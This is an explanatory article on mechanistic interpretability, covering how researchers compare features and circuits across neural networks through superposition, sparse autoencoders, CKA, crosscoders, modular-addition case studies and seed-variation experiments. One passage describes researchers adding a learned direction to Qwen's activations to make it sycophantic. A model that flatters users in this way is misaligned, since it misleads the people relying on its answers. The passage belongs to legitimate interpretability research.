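# Comparing concepts across many neural networks: how architecture and training objective shape what models learn

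## What are concepts in a neural network, and why compare many models?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights govern those steps, and an automatic training procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good enough. Developers don't set the weights by hand, and even they don't know what the trained network computes on the way to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining a network's internal parts and working out what they do. Most of its results come from studying one network at a time. A smaller line of research compares many networks to learn which of those results hold for all of them and which depend on a network's design, its training data or chance.

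### Features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer's activations form a list, or vector, so a layer of 512 neurons represents each input as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A concept is something that a network represents and that a person could name, such as curves, dog faces or French text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the word more broadly to include units of information that people can't describe, but notes that most research keeps to the nameable kind. A feature is the measurable counterpart of a concept. It can be a single neuron that responds to the concept, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of a layer's neurons. Researchers read a feature with direction φ from activations h by multiplying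 the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A large sum means the feature is strongly present.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described what has become the standard example, the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. These early-layer neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues ran several tests to check that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to occur near them. They generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that activated a neuron, it stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

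The same network has features that few people would have thought to look for. Some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blur on the other, which is a useful sign of an object's edge when the background is out of focus. A comparison of networks that starts from a list of familiar human concepts would miss such features.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one of these simpler detectors to a later one form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, and simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions. A person can see from these weights that the later neuron becomes active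 when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

### Superposition

A few layers further on, InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the car feature spreads over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They named this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, or respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

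A toy example shows how a layer with one neuron can represent two features, "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Let French add 1 to the activation and a dog subtract 1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A later layer can use ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, to recover French from h and the dog from −h. This fails only for French texts that mention a dog, because the two contributions cancel. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear in one text out of ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that this share approaches 100% as the two features become rarer, while the best linear readout stays at 50%.

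With more features and more dimensions, the activations become a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, in which each w is the direction of one feature. Reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Superposition causes this interference, which stays low as long as few features are active at once. Many features can fit with little overlap because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so.

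Superposition in large networks is less certain than the frequent use of the word suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. A layer may keep its features at right angles but along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to a mixture of features, even though the layer has enough dimensions for all its features.

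Both explanations create the same difficulty for comparing networks. Suppose one network has a neuron just for cars, while another represents cars with a dozen neurons that also respond to dogs. A neuron-by-neuron comparison will make the car concept look absent from the second network, even though it is only stored differently there.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use, it consists of two steps:

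z = TopK(W(a − b))

reconstruction = zD

Here a is the vector of activations from the layer under study, with d entries, and b is a learned offset of the same length. W is a learned matrix with m rows, where m is larger than d, so the product has more entries than a. TopK keeps the K largest entries of the product and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. The dictionary D also has m rows, each a direction in the original activation space, and zD is the sum of those rows weighted by the entries of z. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize the gap between a and zD over a large collection of activations.

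With 768 activations, a dictionary eight times as wide and K set to 32, the code has 6,144 entries, of which at most 32 are nonzero. For a French sentence about a dog, we might hope to find 3.0 at an entry for French and 1.2 at an entry for dogs. The reconstruction would then contain 3.0 times the French direction plus 1.2 times the dog direction.

Researchers (or, increasingly, other language models) add the concept labels afterwards, since the formula doesn't refer to concepts. They look at the inputs that make an entry largest and describe what these have in common. To check that the network uses the feature, researchers make an intervention, which means they deliberately change the activations along the entry's direction and see whether the output shifts as the label would suggest.

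The dictionaries are imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries reduced its text prediction to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute. Dictionaries also depend on the data used to train them. Those trained on chat transcripts have good entries for refusing a harmful request, which those trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack. More troublingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A difference between two models' dictionaries may therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

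### Architectures and training objectives

An architecture is the layout of a network's computation, apart from its learned weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so one curve detector can find curves anywhere in the image. Each layer works on the output of the previous layer, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

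Transformers underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons then transform each position separately. (Vision transformers do the same with small patches of an image in place of tokens.) The best-known circuit in language models, the induction circuit, uses two attention heads to continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, the first head has marked the position of "Dalloway" with the token before it, "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of "Dalloway".

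A state space model, such as Mamba, stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. It updates this memory with each new token, then computes its output from the updated memory. It can't look back at the earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can attend to any of them, but this takes more computation as the text gets longer. In Mamba, the update rule depends on the current token, so some tokens have a lasting effect on the memory and others have almost none.

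Two networks with the same architecture can still differ in their training objective, the quantity that training optimises. For most language models the objective is next-token prediction, which means that training raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Training an image classifier raises the probability of the correct label. Thasarathan and colleagues chose three vision models because their objectives differ. One, a vision transformer, learned to classify labelled photographs, SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DinoV2 learned from images without labels or captions. The objective could affect which concepts a network learns. For example, InceptionV1's training labels distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and Olah and colleagues were not surprised to find a large number of neurons for parts of dogs. A network that matches holiday pictures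 with captions would gain much less from distinguishing a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier.

### The universality claim

*Zoom In* makes three claims, all of which Olah and colleagues called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They modeled these on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong, but they thought a strong version was worth stating even at that risk. They described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal. They thought proper evidence would show that many models contain the same features, not just correlated ones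 (a detector for fur and a detector for dogs will often be active together), and then that the same pattern of weights connects those features.

Olah and colleagues also considered what would follow if the claim were true, false or partly true. If it were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and with a valid catalogue nobody would need to repeat that work for the same feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about circuits: if they are universal, insights from one model could be applied to others, and analysis would take far less work. Outsiders could also learn a good deal about large models they cannot inspect by studying small, openly available ones.

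If the claim is mostly false, researchers must study each model separately, and their findings will no longer apply when its developer replaces it. Olah and colleagues thought the field would have to focus on a handful of models that are especially important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. They did not think this would be fatal to the research, since circuits could still be real and intelligible within each model. But they asked whether biologists would bother to study cells in general if every species had a completely different set of organelles.

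A possibility between these two is that some findings transfer from one model to another and others do not. Comparative research would be hardest in this case, because a catalogue of findings would have to state the conditions under which each one holds, such as a feature that occurs in image classifiers or a circuit that occurs in transformers above a certain size. Without those conditions, a researcher who has found something in one model cannot know whether to look for it in the next.

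Barez and colleagues divide the claim differently, into weak and strong universality. Weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms, possibly with different internal representations. Strong universality means that the representations converge too, as a theory by Huh and colleagues also predicts. If only the weak form holds, a description such as "the model looks up the earlier occurrence and copies what came next" may apply to another network, but a particular direction in activation space, or an intervention that relies on it, may be useless there.

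### What a single checkpoint leaves open

Little of the existing work can decide between these possibilities, because it wasn't designed to. *Position* (2026), which urges the field to study training itself, observes that most circuit analysis concerns a single model and often a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Sharkey and colleagues report that the vast majority of results come from just three families of models: convolutional image models, and text models of the BERT and GPT types, both of which are transformers. They add that because so much of the research covers only transformers, it does not distinguish what is specific to a model from what is general.

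Suppose a researcher finds an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which other models should also have the circuit and what would justify that claim. The answer depends on which part of the finding one means. GPT-2 may have such a mechanism because of its task, since text is full of repetition and the mechanism helps to predict it. The mechanism's use of two attention heads, one supplying the other, may be due to the architecture; Mamba, for example, has no attention heads. The positions of those heads, say the second head of layer 3 and the fifth head of layer 4, are very likely specific to the checkpoint. Trott points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so another random seed,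 the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, could easily have put the same function in a different head. Further study of GPT-2 alone will not separate these explanations, because any one checkpoint has only one architecture, objective, body of training data and seed.

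## When do two models have the same concept?

Studying a second model helps only if researchers can tell whether it contains what they found in the first. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, a small open language model. These attention heads connect "quick" and "brown" to "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." They are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, but head numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher needs another way to specify what a copy trained from a different random seed must contain for the finding to hold there.

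### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond. He took the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical but researchers still generalise about types of cell by comparing their function, connections and so on. Applied to the noun phrase heads, the axes look like this:

| Axis | The heads in two models correspond if |
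| --- | --- |
| Function | removing them makes both models worse at connecting adjectives to nouns |
| Position | they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through |
| Development | they emerge at about the same point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | they connect to other components in the same way, for example by taking input from heads that attend to the previous token |
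| Configuration | their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Two models can be alike in one respect and differ in another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds for each size. The heads tended to emerge around 1,000 training steps whatever the seed or size, but their position varied more. In the smallest model they were usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. He measured only where the heads attend, so we can't tell from this whether the models use them for the same purpose.

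Trott considers function the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. He thinks the others are still worth checking because two circuits seem more alike if they also develop at the same time or connect to the same components, and a difference on one of these axes may point to its cause in the models' design. Induction heads agree across models on every axis except configuration, which, as far as he knows, nobody has tested for them.

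Whether two networks share a function depends on how much detail we use to describe it. For example, both may add numbers but use different methods, or use the same method with different features.

### Two networks that add modulo 7

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 5 gives 1. Small networks can learn this task almost perfectly, and researchers can test them on every possible pair of inputs. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which the trained networks arranged the numbers in a circle.

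Networks can arrange the numbers around the circle in different orders. A network that uses frequency k places the number x at an angle of 2πkx/7. If k = 1, the numbers go round in the usual order. If k = 2, the angle between consecutive numbers doubles, and the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

Suppose one network uses k = 1 and another uses k = 2, and both score each possible answer c to a + b by

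cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 7, so the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. These are the scores for 3 + 5:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

Both networks output 1, but the closest wrong answers are 0 and 2 if k = 1, and 4 and 5 if k = 2, since these are the neighbours of 1 on each circle. So the networks compute the same sums by the same formula but with different features. The common measures of similarity give conflicting results for such a pair.

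### Correlation between features

The simplest measure is the correlation between activations. A researcher runs both models on the same inputs, records how active every feature is on each input, and calculates the correlation between each feature in model A and each feature in model B. A feature's matching score is the highest correlation it reaches with any partner, and the average over all features gives a score for the two models. Several features in A can have the same partner in B, so a stricter version allows each feature only one partner and looks for the best overall pairing Π:

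score = (1/N) · max over Π of Σ ρ(aᵢ, b_Π(i))

Here N is the number of features in each model, ρ is the correlation, and b_Π(i) is the partner of aᵢ.

Correlation doesn't detect the resemblance between the two adding networks at all. Over the seven numbers, a neuron that follows cos(2πx/7) has a correlation of exactly 0 with one that follows cos(4πx/7), even if either wave is shifted, so no neuron in one network has a match in the other.

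Superposition can also lower the score, even when two models represent exactly the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose each neuron in model A represents one feature, while each neuron in model B mixes n features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, the best correlation between a neuron in A and one in B is 1/√n, or 0.58 for n = 3. If both models mix features in pairs, but A pairs feature 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, while B pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, the best correlation is 0.5.

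Longon and colleagues tested this by training pairs of toy networks from different seeds to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and few neurons had a close match in the other network. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. Comparing dictionary entries instead of neurons sharply raised the similarity score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two smaller networks had stored few of the same features.

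Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and a vision transformer, again with pairs that differed only in seed. Autoencoders raised the score at both transformer layers they tested and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at an intermediate layer of ResNet50. These results are less conclusive than the toy result because nobody knows the true features of a real network. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders might be constructing new representations rather than separating features that were already there. At a minimum, a low neuron-to-neuron score is weak evidence that two models have different concepts.

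### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the need to match individual features. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of model A's activations, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for model B. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the linear version is

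CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one neuron in A varies together with one neuron in B, so the numerator is large if the layers have a lot of variation in common. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating either activation space has no effect on it, so it doesn't matter whether a concept has its own neuron or spreads over a dozen.

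CKA's weakness is that high-variance features dominate it. Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated features at right angles. The first is the same in both models and has ten times the variance of the second, which is unrelated between the models. CKA is then 100/101, or about 0.99, although half the features differ. A rare concept could be entirely absent from one model and the score would barely change. For the two adding networks, CKA between the circles is 0 because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

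Another approach is to fit a linear map from A's activations to B's. In model stitching, a researcher feeds the map's output into the remaining layers of B. If B still works, A's layer contains the information that B needs, in a form that a linear map can extract. This doesn't show that A uses the information. The map may also work in only one direction, if A represents everything that B does and more. Researchers also have to test the map on new inputs, since a map with enough parameters can fit a small set of activations perfectly by chance.

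A linear map can't turn the k = 1 circle into the k = 2 circle. The k = 1 circle contains the necessary information, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, but extracting it requires squaring, which isn't linear. A more flexible map would succeed, so whether the two networks count as having the same concept depends on how flexible a map the researcher allows. An unrestricted map could learn to do the addition itself, and we would then learn little about either network from its success.

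### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the standard version. For each piece of text, the activations of models A and B pass through separate encoder matrices. The crosscoder averages the results and keeps only the largest entries, which gives a single code for both models. Two decoders then reconstruct each model's activations from that code. (Thasarathan and colleagues' universal sparse autoencoders also give several models a common code.)

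Every entry i in the dictionary therefore has two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, R is 0.9, and the entry contributes mostly to reconstructing A. A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only A has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only B has it.

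This solves the matching problem because each entry is already paired across the models, and a person can look at the inputs that activate it to see what the models share. But training favours shared entries. Only a few entries can be active at a time, and one that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations with known concepts and found that crosscoders learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two language models from different developers, even the 500 entries that leaned furthest towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89. The 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen averaged 0.17. To counter the bias towards shared entries, their variant reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

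R also compares only the lengths of the two directions, so an entry with R = 0.5 could still affect the two models' outputs differently. Dictionaries can differ from one training run to the next, so researchers shouldn't rely on a single crosscoder to list what two models share.

### Interventions

All these measures compare activations. To test whether two features have the same function, researchers can remove each one from its model and check whether the models lose the same ability, or strengthen each one and check whether the outputs change in the same way.

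Jiralerspong and Bricken ran this kind of test across architectures. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared crosscoder entries closest to it, and combined the corresponding Qwen directions into a new one. Adding this new direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. Because they had found the original direction without using the crosscoder, the result is good evidence that the crosscoder had aligned at least this part of the two models.

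Whether two networks appear to share a concept can depend on the intervention used to compare them. If each of the two adding networks has only one circle, removing it reduces both to guessing, so the circles look equivalent. Moving the number 3 one-seventh of a turn around each circle shows that the networks arrange the numbers differently. The k = 1 network then treats 3 as 4 and gives 2 as the answer to 3 + 5. On the k = 2 circle, the same move takes 3 to the position of 0, so that network answers 5.

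Interventions usually require some idea of what a component does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such network, so they generate a sample by altering or removing components that play no part in a model's behaviour on a task. The resulting variants should still use the same algorithm.

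The Congruity measure compares two variants of model A with one variant of model B. It tests whether the first variant of A has activations closer to those of the second variant of A or to those of B, based on how well a linear map converts between them. The test is then repeated with A and B swapped. If A and B use the same algorithm, the variant of the same model should be closer only about half the time, and Congruity is close to 1. If that variant is always closer, Congruity is 0.

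Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between networks whose algorithms they knew because they had written them. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs as transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it can also indicate how different two algorithms are.

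Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why.

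The method still requires knowing which components belong to the circuit, because it must leave them unchanged. It also relies on linear maps. Variants of the k = 1 network would keep their k = 1 circle and so resemble one another more than they resemble the k = 2 network. Congruity would presumably classify the two networks as different algorithms, though most people would call them the same algorithm with a different setting.

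### False agreement

Two models can also get a high similarity score for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, most commonly because they receive the same inputs. If a collection contains bright beach photographs and dark street scenes, almost any two networks will respond differently to the two groups, which raises their similarity score. Even a network with random weights tends to give similar activations to similar images. A feature for sand and a feature for brightness may correlate strongly on this collection, but a few photographs of snow would distinguish them, because snow would activate only the brightness feature.

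Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce plausible features, with automated interpretability scores close to those from trained models. This can happen because an untrained language model still gives each token its own random vector, and later layers pass on much of that information. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that is active on the word "Tuesday", and a person who looks at the examples will label it correctly, even though training the model played no part in producing it.

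An untrained network is a useful control. Suppose two trained models have an average matching score of 0.60, but one of them reaches 0.45 with an untrained copy of the other. Most of the agreement can then be explained without learned concepts. Interventions also help, because removing an untrained model's "Tuesday" feature can't damage an ability the model never had.

A comparison of dictionaries needs both a random autoencoder and an untrained network as controls, especially since Shi and colleagues found that barely trained autoencoders can do well on common evaluations. Longon and colleagues used a random autoencoder to check whether matching scores rose merely because an autoencoder's output has more dimensions and fewer active entries than the original activations. An untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the inputs and the architecture.

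### The dispute over modular addition

Better measures don't settle every disagreement. Researchers have studied modular addition for years in networks small enough to examine completely, and they still disagree about whether different networks solve it the same way.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. The network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles, a method that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the Clock. For example, in addition modulo 7 with frequency k = 1, 3 is at 154° and 5 is at 257°. The sum is 411°, or 51° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 1. To add the angles, the network must multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible.

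Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, which they called the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For instance, the midpoints of 3 and 5, 0 and 1, and 2 and 6 all lie on the line for the answer 1. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Its scores contain an extra factor:

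|cos(πk(a − b)/7)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

The factor is small if a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 0 + 3 it is 0.22 if k = 1 but 0.90 if k = 2, so a network with both circles can use one where the other is weak. Zhong and colleagues saw this in a Pizza network trained on addition modulo 59. It got 33% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91% with three.

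They used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. They measured this with distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.85 for a typical Clock network, which had ordinary attention, and 0.17 for a typical Pizza network, which gave every token the same fixed weight. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Some networks used neither method, and some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Networks trained on identical data had learned different methods, which looked like a counterexample to universality.

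Another argument concerned groups, which include modular addition. A group has a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Shuffles of a deck of cards form a group because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Adding angles is a special case, since a rotation can be written as a matrix. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism based on cosets. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. Modulo 6, the cosets for division by 3 are {0,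 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

McCracken and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible and that all the modular addition networks use versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A network could compute several small remainders and select the one answer that fits them all.

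This can't work exactly for a prime number such as 7 or 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. In the example, a neuron with k = 1 that responds most to the answer 1 is also active for its neighbours 0 and 2. With k = 2, the corresponding neuron is active for 4, 1 and 5, so only 1 is in both sets. If one network had both frequencies and added the two rows of scores in the table, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one would grow from 0.38 to 1.60.

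From this point of view, the choice of frequency is a minor detail. Replacing every number x with 4x turns the k = 2 circle into the k = 1 circle, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues applied the same kind of relabelling to neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simple multilayer perceptrons, and the neurons' responses then looked alike. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this trend.

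Some differences remain. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. In deeper transformers, later layers also contain more complicated waves that the perceptrons don't need. The algorithm covers all these cases because it is a template that leaves the details open. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. This is a reasonable use of the word "algorithm", but networks will always agree more when the template is looser.

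A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same even in detail. The researchers examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. If the networks added angles there, the points for all pairs of numbers should form a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as the Pizza method predicts, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in both kinds of network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

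They also trained perceptrons that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first. In these networks the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't count this as an exception to universality, because a linear projection of the torus gives the disc. By that standard, two networks can have the same representation even if one network's version has half as many dimensions as the other's.

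The study doesn't settle the dispute. Its seven authors include all five from the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent check. The remaining differences between Clock and Pizza networks were small but statistically significant, and some may come from training settings, since the two kinds had different learning rates and weight decay. The two sides also focus on different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues' measures describe its outputs, while the most striking evidence against them comes from the first layer.

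Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The k = 1 and k = 2 networks give the same answers, follow the same template and arrange the numbers in a circle, but no individual neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Whether they have "the same concept" depends on which of these facts matters for the purpose at hand. The shared template is enough for what Barez and colleagues call weak universality, but copying an intervention from one network to the other would require translating between their features. The claim that networks learn circular features for modular addition has broad support, but the claim that they learn the same features is false if "same" means having the same frequencies.

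## How much changes when only the random seed changes?

Any comparison between architectures or training objectives needs a baseline for how much two runs of the same design differ. Suppose the average matching score between a transformer and a state space model is 0.55. If two copies of the transformer trained from different seeds score 0.90 against each other, changing the architecture had a large effect. If the copies score only 0.58, nearly all of the mismatch occurs even without changing the architecture. If pairs of copies range from 0.50 to 0.65, then 0.55 is an ordinary score for two transformers.

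A comparison of concepts across networks depends partly on two random seeds, the one used to train each model and the one used to train any sparse autoencoder on that model's activations.

### Neurons and attention heads

*Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of image classifiers with different seeds, matched neurons by the correlation of their activations. Karl Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that some neurons had a single partner in the other network, while others corresponded only within subspaces. A subspace is a flat region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Two groups of neurons can cover the same subspace, and so carry the same information, even if no neuron in either group has its own partner.

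Individual neurons in language models rarely match across seeds. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and classed only 1 to 5% of neurons as universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs in different models. Longon and colleagues showed that superposition can hide shared features from a comparison of neurons, so the share of common concepts may be much higher.

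Researchers can compare attention heads across seeds using the PolyPythias, a public collection of Pythia models retrained from different seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott searched two sizes of Pythia for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the cue that settles its meaning, for instance from "lamb" to "marinated". These heads are more specialised than the previous-token heads that Trott compared across seeds. Rivière and Trott also set out to test the candidate heads further by removing them. A researcher could repeat the search and the removal test on a copy trained from another seed.

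### Models that learn different rules

Changing the seed can also lead a model to learn a different rule, even if ordinary tests show no difference. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, such as (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers only on strings missing from the training data, such as ))((, which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested.

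The researchers trained 270 models, using 15 random seeds for each of 18 combinations of settings. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires.

Depth and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) had the largest influence on which rule a model learned, so these totals don't measure the effect of the seed. The 30 one-layer models without weight decay are a better test because they differed only in seed and number of attention heads, and the number of heads made no significant difference. On unfamiliar strings, 12 of these models counted brackets, while the other 18 used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The cruder rule would have failed on many familiar strings, where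 the same 18 models performed almost perfectly. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

They also varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. The two had similar effects, and in the most extreme cases either one changed accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

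Some of these differences were visible inside the models before anyone tested them on unfamiliar strings. In a nested string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend mainly to positions where this condition holds, or mainly to positions where it fails. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

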